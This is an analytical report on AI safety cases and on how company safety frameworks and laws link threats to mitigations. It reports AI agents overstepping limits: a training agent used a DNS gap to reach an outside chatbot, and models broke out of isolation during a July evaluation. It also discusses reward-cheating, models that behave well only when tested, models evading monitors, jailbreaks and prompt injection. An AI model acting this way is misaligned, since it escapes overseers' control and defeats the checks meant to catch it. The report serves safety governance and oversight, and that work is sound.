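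The same formula can measure the value of protections outside the company. Better checks by chemical suppliers would lower the chance of success in every column, and better emergency care would lower D.

#### Threshold and reaction time

Before release, the estimated uplift must be below the threshold. Afterwards, the red team keeps working and looks for jailbreaks where real attackers would, including on black markets. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

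Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure "arbitrary", a placeholder for however long a developer needs. They check it with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, suddenly appears. The risk rises gradually because novices still need time to carry out their plans. With the example's settings, it takes three months to pass the threshold, so one month seems fast enough.

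### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

Acme passed with an uplift of 0.7 against a limit of 1, but a modest change in one assumption would reverse the result. If attackers lose one month for each useful month, instead of two, a person with three months gets as far as someone with six weeks on the unprotected model, and a person with a year gets as far as someone with six months. If six weeks gives a 2 percent chance of success and six months gives 10 percent, the uplift is 1.5. Acme can at least test the assumption about lost time, since its red team's job is to estimate it.

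It can't test the number of attempts, a, in the same way. The value of a is an expert guess about how many people will try to commit a very rare crime, and doubling it from 100 to 200 raises the uplift to 1.4. Clymer and colleagues also assume that the model affects risk only through time. A chatbot that made people more confident might lead more of them to try, and the formula doesn't account for that.

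A smaller assumption is that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. In the test, the developer patches a jailbreak after a tester has used it for three requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first. Real users face only the 24-hour cycle, so the safeguards in the test are stricter than the real ones. Clymer and colleagues call this change conservative because experts judge that the extra answers wouldn't help a novice. If the experts are wrong, a novice who buys a new jailbreak in the morning can collect useful answers until the next morning, and the red team didn't measure the effect of that longer access.

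A footnote counts noticing the problem as part of the one-month reaction time, but in the claim itself the month starts when the developer identifies the rising risk. On the second reading, the developer has two of the simulation's three months to detect the problem. If a jailbreak circulates privately for ten weeks before the red team finds it, a developer that then takes the full month to react will be too late. The simulation also assumes that news of the jailbreak brings no extra attempts, which seems optimistic.

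The case also depends on T2. It claims that the safeguards will stay in place, and part of its evidence is that no outsider seems both motivated and able to remove them. The case makes this judgement about weight security in a single sentence, but most of the red-team work would be worthless if it were wrong.

The generic pathway Y is also a problem. Some of the evidence fits only biological weapons, although Clymer and colleagues say their case does not depend on a particular threat. For example, they dismiss the possibility that somebody secretly planted bad behaviour in the training data, arguing that nobody able to do that would want to help novices develop pathogens. A developer who adapted the case to cyberattacks could not rely on this argument, because a criminal group might want to plant a weakness in a model that writes code.

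Clymer and colleagues describe the uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain inputs. They accept that some of its assumptions are false, but say that developers can make each one cautious. A developer that is too cautious keeps "crying wolf" and burdens itself unnecessarily. They also admit that the method suits slow harms. A month is far too long if a few answers are enough to cause a disaster, or if the disaster follows within days, and they leave that problem open.

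### Defeaters and confidence

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Acme might claim that skilled testers need months to get past its safeguards, and cite a red-team test as evidence. One defeater would be a jailbreak on a public forum that gets past the safeguards in an afternoon, which would show that the claim is false. Another would be that Acme hired testers who had never attacked a language model. In that case the claim might still be true, but the test would no longer be a reason to believe it.

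Acme should write down every defeater it can think of and deal with each one by finding evidence against it, changing the claim, or recording it as a remaining doubt. Clymer and colleagues do this in places. For example, one defeater for any safety test is that the model behaves well only because it is being tested, and they answer that models do not seem able to keep up such an act through safety testing. This judgement was about the models of early 2025, so a developer would have to reassess it for a model released in December 2026.

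Some doubt remains even after this work, and it accumulates across claims. The Clymer case rests on about ten lowest-level claims. If a reviewer is 95 percent sure of each one and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. If the errors are not independent, it could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. Independence is doubtful here because the evidence listed for six of the ten claims includes expert judgement, which may come from the same few people each time.

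A 40 percent chance that some claim is false does not mean a 40 percent chance of disaster, because many errors would do little harm. For example, if a red team was slightly less skilled than the developer thought, the estimate might change by a few percent.

But doubt matters a great deal when the objective is very strict. Suppose the limit is one in ten million a year, as in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, and a developer's argument puts the risk at half of that. If there is a 1 percent chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and the risk would then be one in 10,000, that possibility alone adds one in a million to the risk, ten times the limit. To stay under the limit, the developer would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure of the argument, and nobody can be that sure of an argument about a new kind of system. The developer would need a separate reason to think the risk is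 low even if its main argument fails.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a real template, the cyber inability argument. They found the numbers hard to justify, although trying to produce them could improve the case. The 60 percent above is useful in the same way, because a reviewer who has to give each claim a number soon finds out which claims nobody has checked.

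### Cases that confirm a decision

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent one would have found the fire hazard and prevented the loss. The people who prepared it had treated the work largely as paperwork, because the Nimrod had flown for decades and everyone involved assumed it was safe anyway.

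Nancy Leveson, an engineer and one of the inventors of STPA, argued in 2011 that this danger is built into the method, because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and usually find some. She wanted engineers to look for ways a system could be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective.

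AI companies have strong reasons to fall into the same habit. A company that has spent a year and a lot of money on a model will usually want to release it, and its own staff write the safety case. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has objected that safety cases have bad effects on how people think, and has argued that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly, which engineers call "paper safety". In established practice, the case is based on risk management that starts before the system is built, so most of the work is gathering evidence. They give a similar answer to Bowen and colleagues, who wrote that under British military standards from 1997 a developer needs only one compelling case and can then stop testing. Military assurance continues until the equipment is retired.

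These replies show that good safety cases exist, but they don't show that a company under commercial pressure will write one. The flawed Nimrod safety case came from an industry with decades of experience and a full set of standards.

A more practical remedy is to pay someone to argue against the safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen suggested in 2024 that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are unconvinced, because engineers first proposed risk cases as a replacement for safety cases and the British defence ministry rejected them. That decision is a weak argument against the 2024 suggestion, which keeps the safety case and adds a second team to argue the other side, as nobody did for the Nimrod.

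### What AI safety cases omit

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. Most AI safety cases deal with the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. A developer who only tests a finished model lacks the rest of that evidence, even if the tests find no problem.

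The Clymer case, for example, starts with a model that can already help a novice cause large-scale harm, and examines whether the safeguards contain it. It doesn't consider whether the developer could have removed the dangerous material from the training data, which might have made the safeguards less important. The case does extend beyond release, since the developer keeps testing and has a rule for responding to bad results, but it leaves out everything before the model was finished.

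Feakins and colleagues offer a template safety argument that covers two hazardous events: the model having dangerous chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities, and deceptive alignment. For each, the developer has to show controls during development, at release and afterwards. For Acme's T1, that would mean adding a claim about training data above the claims about filters.

Feakins and colleagues also want AI developers to define hazards more consistently. Some AI safety cases count a harm only if it is catastrophic, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard at any scale, and they question whether it should count as one only when the expected damage exceeds a billion dollars.

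Acme's card also doesn't name anybody who accepted the residual risk, which is the risk from whatever its classifier misses. In established practice, somebody owns that risk and must either accept it or spend more to reduce it. British regulators expect companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning they can stop only when a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

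Feakins and colleagues' example of residual risk analysis is less convincing. In it, training data contains weapons-related information. Training on human feedback reduces the danger, and a second kind of training reduces it further. The risk owner may then accept an increase in sycophancy, the habit of flattering users, which is a possible side effect of the first kind of training. But the example never states how much weapons risk remains, which the owner would need to know.

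AI researchers also disagree about organisational culture. Hilton and colleagues, writing on open problems in AI safety cases, imply that arguments about culture and training matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues argue the reverse, because the harder a system is to understand, the more its safety depends on the people around it. The Nimrod example supports their view, since the hazard could have been found but the people responsible did not look properly.

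### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI moved the idea to an earlier stage. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI ability brings new complexity. At about the same time, OpenAI paused training its latest models after a growing number of reports that AI agents had gained access to sensitive areas and behaved unexpectedly.

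卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, goes through the guidelines item by item for a Chinese financial news site. Another Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), includes one more, about the later uses of a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. Some of the items name a threat and some do not:

| What the guidelines ask for | Does the item name a threat? |
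|---|---|
| Find and repair flawed training tasks | Yes: a model learns to get high scores by cheating |
| Track whether a model recognises tests and adapts to them | Yes: a model behaves well only during tests |
| Identify every later use of a misaligned model | Yes: its outputs affect other work, for example as training data or grades |
| Secure the closed environments in which models run, and keep attacking them to find flaws | In part: security flaws, with no attacker or pathway |
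| Monitor training, and pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | In part: known types of misalignment |
| Keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter | No |
| Have another member of staff write a dissent report | No |
| Give each senior reviewer a veto, and count safety in managers' performance reviews | No |
| Give internal oversight bodies and auditors access, and prepare to pause runs if a new problem undermines the case | No |
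| Investigate serious incidents and publish the findings | No |

The rows marked "No" are mostly general measures, which a strict trace undervalues. For example, records make investigations possible, and a veto gives a worried reviewer the power to act. Another of these measures is the dissent report, in which a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. It targets the fault that Haddon-Cave and Leveson described, so Acme could trace it to the danger of a bad argument even though it doesn't stop attackers.

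The guidelines also begin before the model is finished, which addresses part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint. They offer less on objectives. The items 卜 lists do not include a maximum acceptable risk for a training run, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether to continue. The monitoring item is also incomplete, since a monitor built to catch known types of misalignment may miss a new one. The list does not include theft of the weights as a threat, though they could be stolen during training and some of the security work would help prevent that.

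The reviewers with a veto include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Some of them may also be responsible for the training run. Each can stop the run alone, so a reviewer who wants it to continue can't overrule one who doesn't. This safeguard is weaker if all of them face the same pressure to keep up with competitors.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against a popular proposal under which a company must halt development if outside auditors find its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to fall back on unprincipled judgements, and Westover expects that pressure would prevail and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". Westover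 also objects that blocking releases may come too late and would not stop thieves from stealing a company's research methods.

Reviewing training runs deals with part of the timing problem, since a company can stop before it has a finished model, but it doesn't protect research methods. Buhl and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a company that can't make a compelling safety case should not go ahead. Westover predicts that companies will go ahead anyway. Outsiders could test this prediction by counting how often a veto or an unanswered alert stops a run, but the guidelines, as 卜 reports them, promise publication only after investigations of serious incidents.

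## What companies' safety frameworks connect

A safety case covers one model or one training run, but a developer's frontier safety framework has to cover every model it builds until the next revision, including some not yet designed, so it can connect threats to mitigations only in general terms. Some frameworks do this much more clearly than others. Acme's T1, in which a person with modest skills uses a model to make a chemical or biological weapon, is a good threat for comparing them because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta all plan for it.

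### Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. Its main part is a table that lists, for each capability threshold, Anthropic's own plans and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

A model crosses the threshold for T1 when it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. For such models, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, red-teaming, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and security controls. Some trusted users are exempt from the classifiers.

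In the industry column, Anthropic says a developer should make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. To prevent misuse of the product, the developer needs restrictions, or quick detection of misuse, that attackers can't reliably get around with jailbreaks. To prevent theft, it needs precautions such as central control over outside software. This is close to a full trace because it includes a named attacker, two pathways and a mitigation for each. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but won't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

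The next row covers novel weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more. The attacker here is a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic recommends that developers make jailbreaks and theft unlikely even for attackers like these, which would probably take level 4 security on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. (The scale runs from 1 to 5, and level 4 should stop most operations by the most capable states.)

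Anthropic's own plan for novel weapons is weaker. It will extend protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, study the most worrying pathways and share policy ideas with governments. For T1 and sabotage by AI, Anthropic also says it expects to meet the industry standard, but it does not say this for novel weapons, the more destructive threat.

For T3, in which a model acts against its developer, Anthropic's plan contains hardly any mitigations. The company commits to periodic risk reports that describe its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. These reports can reveal a missing barrier, but they don't stop a model from acting. The barriers are in the industry column and include code review, limits on what each model can reach and monitoring of its behaviour inside the company.

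The first version of Anthropic's framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate mitigations in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. An early edition of METR's comparison lists conditions for halting development among the elements that company policies shared. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment to pause in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

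That may be true, but a gap in the trace now has less serious consequences. Under the old policy, a missing mitigation was supposed to stop the work. Now Anthropic describes the gap in a risk report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead. If their case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models make the risk unavoidable anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve. Anthropic now promises to delay only when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

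### Google's reasons for each security level

In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), Google analyses the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and sets each "critical capability level" at the smallest set of abilities a model would need for them. For T1, a model reaches the level if, in Google's "reference scenarios", it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm on a severe scale. The framework does not describe those scenarios, so readers cannot see which routes the threshold is based on.

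Google publishes a reason for each security level it recommends. For T1 it recommends level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Its reason is that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable thieves. This connects the mitigation to an attacker, and because the reasoning is public, anyone can look for weaknesses in it. One weakness is that the person who steals the model need not be the person who uses it to make a weapon. A state's hackers could steal the weights and later leak them, which would give the model to people with few resources. Google notes that a leak could be highly damaging, but its argument about ability to steal considers only the likely users.

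Google also recommends level 2+ for cyberattacks, but for a different reason. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want a model that could aid such attacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation, the barriers on the right of the bow-tie, to limit the damage after a theft. It therefore accepts a weaker barrier against theft, on the left, and concludes that the benefits of higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation.

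The safeguards on a released model are much less definite. They "may include" safety training, account moderation, user verification and several other measures. Google commits to a procedure rather than to particular safeguards. Staff develop safeguards, test them, assess the residual risk and, if the model has reached a critical level, write a safety case. "The appropriate governance function", which the framework does not identify further, then decides whether the risk is acceptable.

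In that assessment, Google may consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. If so, releasing Google's model is less likely to add much risk. This reasoning is sound for a single company, because an attacker would probably choose the easier model. But every company except the one with the weakest safeguards could use the same argument, and none of them would have a reason to improve. The same safeguards with the same test results could also fail the assessment in May and pass in June because a competitor had released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

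### OpenAI's two frameworks

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two main thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September 2026, designates Astra as the company's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

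*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never stated how sure it must be that its safeguards work. It also points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. A model that became very good at deceiving its supervisors would not trigger those safeguards until it also got better at hacking.

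OpenAI wrote its other framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for regulators. It has three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. T1 belongs in the second weapons tier, which covers models that give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. This description specifies the attacker, the kind of weapon and the baseline.

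OpenAI's framework does not attach a mitigation to any of its tiers. In a separate section, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures that suit the model and its release, and commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk is too high. If a model rose from tier 1 to tier 3, a reader could not tell from the framework which protection should change. OpenAI does require a written justification for accepting the risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

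The tiers for loss of control are odd in another way, because they describe the failure of one safeguard, monitoring. A tier 2 model can reliably evade detection in a variety of tests, including detection by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. At tier 3, monitoring can't reliably detect whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI's staff can use these tiers to see what will stop working, but the framework doesn't specify the replacement they would need.

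In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds, and that most of the document dated from 2023.

### Meta, xAI and Amazon

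Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, starts from catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, Meta works out threat scenarios that could lead to it and identifies the model abilities that would make each scenario possible. The scenarios distinguish states from other attackers and skilled people from unskilled ones. Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "substantially contribute" to one of these scenarios.

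This keeps the assessment tied to the pathway for longer than a test of ability alone would. Once the safeguards are in place, Meta usually repeats the threat modelling to see how much the protected model would still contribute. For T1, staff would estimate how much the model helps an unskilled attacker, first without safeguards and then with them. Because both estimates concern the same scenario, the evidence is less likely to end up addressing a different threat, as Acme's payment fraud figures did. A lot still depends on how Meta interprets "substantially".

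Meta also releases the weights of some models, which removes most of the barriers against T1 at once. Meta treats a switch from closed to open release as a reason to update its published risk assessment. The updated assessment would have to rely mostly on an inability argument, because few safeguards would be left to test.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contains the figure that is easiest to check. Under it, xAI would deploy a system only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. This measures the safeguards directly, which a capability threshold does not. It is also lenient, since at that limit the safeguards would miss as many requests as Acme's classifier, which a persistent attacker could usually get past.

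Amazon's framework, from February 2025, is more conventional. Its threshold is expert-level, interactive help that would let a non-specialist reliably produce and use such a weapon. Amazon commits not to release a model past that threshold without appropriate safeguards, and gives examples of these safeguards.

For T1, the connections look like this:

| Framework | Threshold | Mitigation | Evidence | Is the mitigation linked to a pathway? |
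|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Significant help to people with basic technical training | ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that the risk stays low, expected but not guaranteed | Yes, to use of the product and to theft |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | Security level 2+, with release safeguards chosen case by case | Tests, a residual risk assessment and a safety case | For theft only |
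| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | High capability | Safeguards before release | A judgement that they "sufficiently" minimise the risk | No |
| OpenAI, Governance Framework, May 2026 | Meaningful help to novices, compared with 2021 tools | "Appropriate" measures | A written justification for accepting the risk | No |
| Meta, version 2 | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Safeguards that Meta has defined, implemented and validated | Usually a repeat of the threat modelling | Indirectly, through the scenario |
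| xAI, August 2025 | No more than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered | Refusals and filters | The answer rate itself | No |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Expert-level help to non-specialists | Appropriate safeguards, with examples | An evaluation of the safeguards | No |

### Capability levels and stages of development

Companies apply most of these mitigations when a model reaches a set capability level. The level determines when a company should act, but not which step of the pathway it should block. A model that can guide a novice through making a toxic agent has crossed the threshold whether attackers are most likely to jailbreak it, split up their questions or steal it, and each of these methods needs a different defence.

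Anthropic's highest threshold has this problem. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. Doubling means two years' worth of progress in one year, so if computing power and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, they would multiply it by 81. Crossing the threshold calls for ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, deeper alignment tests, and a red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them.

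These measures address theft, sabotage and misuse, but the threshold describes only a speed. Anthropic separates the threats again in the industry column, where a developer has to argue that outside users, malicious insiders and the models themselves are each unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Google recommends RAND security levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and adds that security also protects against a model copying itself out. The RAND scale doesn't fit that threat, because a model trying to copy itself out, like Acme's coding agent, starts with access that an outside thief lacks. Google concedes in a footnote that RAND did not specifically design its framework for this case.

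OpenAI ties its monitoring to capability too. Until the summer of 2026, it mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. In July, models broke out of their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation, which was in neither category. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". It monitors every use of Astra with tools.

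The rule is blunt, and the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the model use it covers, but nobody has to guess which run is dangerous. The cut-off may be less well chosen. The main model in the July break-out was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI seems to have based the cut-off on the last model that caused trouble. That leaves open what a large team of slightly weaker agents could do.

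#### OpenAI's November account

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards by stage of development. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring once staff start using a model in their ordinary work. After public release, investigating suspicious users also becomes important.

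The stage of development partly indicates which threat a mitigation addresses. During training, a model has no customers to misuse it, so T1 hardly arises, but the model may not yet have had the safety training that comes before release. The details under the headings connect mitigations to threats more exactly. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises these details.

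For research, OpenAI describes a clear pathway in which a model in training reaches the internet. Three barriers are meant to block it: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break through these barriers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the work automatically. This part of the account lacks only an estimate of the remaining risk.

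On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in the DNS settings (DNS is the system that turns internet names into addresses) and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. This got past the isolation barrier, but the monitor detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours. Under its August rule, staff who receive a highest-priority alert should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. If this alert had that priority, OpenAI acted about two hours late.

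日本時事新聞 also reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The September case suggests that issuing the order takes longer than carrying it out, so the automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second response time.

The connection is weaker at the next stage, when staff use a model that can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. OpenAI names a pathway here too, in which the model sends out confidential data, and it monitors all use of frontier models partly to catch this. But it also relies more on alignment, which it considers too unreliable to prevent harm on its own during research. Before a model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of real coding work, which should make the tests harder to recognise. A misaligned model that still recognised them could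 pass and gain far more access, so this step depends on the quality of the tests.

For released models, investigators can combine evidence from several accounts. This would help with the twenty questions on Acme's line, especially if the person spreads them over several accounts. OpenAI's investigators also look for cyber and biological misuse, customers who copy a model by training another on its answers, and misbehaviour by the model itself. The figures in 日本時事新聞's summary measure how fast OpenAI detects and stops problems, but not how often a dangerous answer gets through, which readers would most want to know about T1.

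### Threats that nobody has listed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, argues that the frameworks address threats people already understand but neglect unknown ones. Thresholds make this hard to avoid, because a company can set one only for a danger it can describe. Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the listed levels has an acceptable risk "for further development and deployment", even if it poses a threat that nobody has thought of.

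Later versions partly address this. Meta's framework now covers loss of control, which was missing from the version METR compared in December 2025. Meta also identifies outcomes that might be catastrophic but it can't yet measure rigorously, and it holds workshops with experts to look for new ones. Google says it keeps looking for new risk domains. Its April update introduced lower "tracked" levels, but these mostly help it catch familiar dangers earlier.

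Anthropic's proposal is the most ambitious. At its highest threshold, developers should argue that their models have no dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. This argument has to cover routes to catastrophe that nobody has listed. Anthropic also wants analysts to consider that AI systems may have manipulated the evidence. These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet them itself.

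The companies have better ways to find new threats, but an unlisted threat still triggers no specific mitigation until somebody adds it to the list. Measures that apply to a whole stage of development handle unlisted threats better. General monitoring caught an agent consulting a chatbot through DNS without anyone having to predict that it would. The measures in OpenAI's November account are harder to trace to specific threats because they are broad, but their breadth also makes them more useful against unexpected ones. This reply to MIRI has a limit, because broad monitoring won't help against a model that monitoring can't catch, and OpenAI's third tier for loss of control describes such a model.

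### What the law requires

Under California's SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and bases its mitigations on the results of its assessments. The review of those mitigations must cover both release and extensive in-house use. The law therefore requires companies to connect thresholds to mitigations, but they can do this without naming any threat pathway.

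If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a frontier developer, though a public finding that it broke the law could hurt it more. The rule also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. If Acme writes that it will test its classifier every month and then misses a month, it has broken the law, but it probably hasn't if it wrote only that it would test "as appropriate". A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model has already depended on what such wording commits a company to.

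OpenAI designates the Governance Framework as its framework under the California law and keeps the Preparedness Framework as a separate document. The penalty for breaking one's own framework therefore applies to the Governance Framework, which gives no mitigation for any tier. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses California's requirements in separate compliance documents. If either company breaks a promise in the Preparedness Framework or the Responsible Scaling Policy, the law's ban on misleading statements may still apply.

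The European Commission's Code is more demanding about attackers. Under Measure 6.1, a signatory must set a security goal that specifies which threat actors it should withstand, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state, so Acme could not just write "weight security" in its table. Measure 5.1, on safety mitigations, is looser. The mitigations must be appropriate, robust against pressure such as jailbreaking, and suited to how the company releases the model, but the signatory doesn't have to assign each one to a pathway.

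More of the trace should appear in the model report, which a signatory sends to the EU's AI Office. The report has to describe the company's analysis of each risk, the safety mitigations, how they meet Measure 5.1, and their limits. It also has to explain how the security measures achieve the security goal. An official with this report could probably fill in most of a table like Acme's. The public will usually see less. For instance, OpenAI's Governance Framework is only the "publicly available summary" of the company's framework under the Code.

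The Code also steers companies towards capability levels, because it calls for measurable tiers of risk defined by what a model can do. OpenAI has such tiers for three of the four risks the Code specifies, but not for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. Connecting manipulation to monitoring is sensible, but it doesn't fit the Code's scheme well.

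New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. GovAI observes that company frameworks were a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. That helps explain why all three sets of rules are more specific about thresholds than about pathways.

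## AI principles, standards and lists of mitigations

Frontier safety frameworks cover only the most severe risks. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google wrote that its other safety practices address the remaining risks "in accordance with our AI Principles". Someone worried about a biased hiring tool would therefore have to start from a statement of values and trace it to a threat, a mitigation and evidence.

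### Following a principle down

Google's *AI Principles*, revised in February 2025, cover innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Under responsible development, Google promises "rigorous design, testing, monitoring, and safeguards" to mitigate harmful outcomes and avoid unfair bias. Unfair bias is at least a recognisable harm, but Google doesn't specify in that sentence who suffers it or through which product.

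The next document down, Google's *Progress Report* (2026), describes how policies lead to tests, and tests to mitigations such as further training and safety filters. Google's content policies cover areas including child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information. Google reports that its Gemini 3 model flatters users less and is better protected against cyber misuse and prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Neither list mentions bias, so anyone tracing the principle on bias finds a general description of testing and has to look elsewhere for a result.

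The same report contains a much better trace, for the agent in Google's Chrome browser. The threat is that a web page uses prompt injection to turn the agent against its user. Google lists a classifier that checks each page, a second model that vetoes actions the user didn't intend, limits on the data the agent can reach, and human confirmation of payments. Automated red-teaming systems attack these defenses, but Google doesn't report how often the attacks succeed. The trace starts from a threat, and Google could have written it without having any AI principles.

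Google's 2018 principles also listed uses of AI that the company ruled out, including weapons and "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles, well, it has others*). Google dropped the list in its 2025 revision (Daily Sabah, *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance*, 2025). It now promises "appropriate human oversight" in line with international law and human rights. A ban is easier to check because one surveillance contract could show that Google had broken it, whereas people can disagree about whether oversight was appropriate.

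OpenAI published its first statement of principles, the Charter, in 2018. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the company today. *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) concludes that OpenAI is now less concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI) than with spreading its technology widely, although its stated mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

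Under "Resilience", Altman says that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen, a threat close to T1. He proposes a society-wide defence with countermeasures that work against any pathogen. Such defences belong on the right of the bow-tie diagram because they limit the damage after an attacker has succeeded, and OpenAI would depend on governments and other companies to build most of them. Altman promises money from OpenAI's foundation but does not specify who will build what, or how anyone would know that enough had been done. He also expects periods when OpenAI must help solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This resembles a commitment to pause, but it does not set a capability threshold that would trigger the pause.

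Microsoft uses its Responsible AI Standard to turn its six AI principles into requirements for its products. It wrote the second version in 2022 because product teams needed concrete guidance on what the principles meant. Microsoft has since rebuilt the Standard, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Core requirements now apply to every model, platform and application, and further requirements apply to particular cases, such as AI agents.

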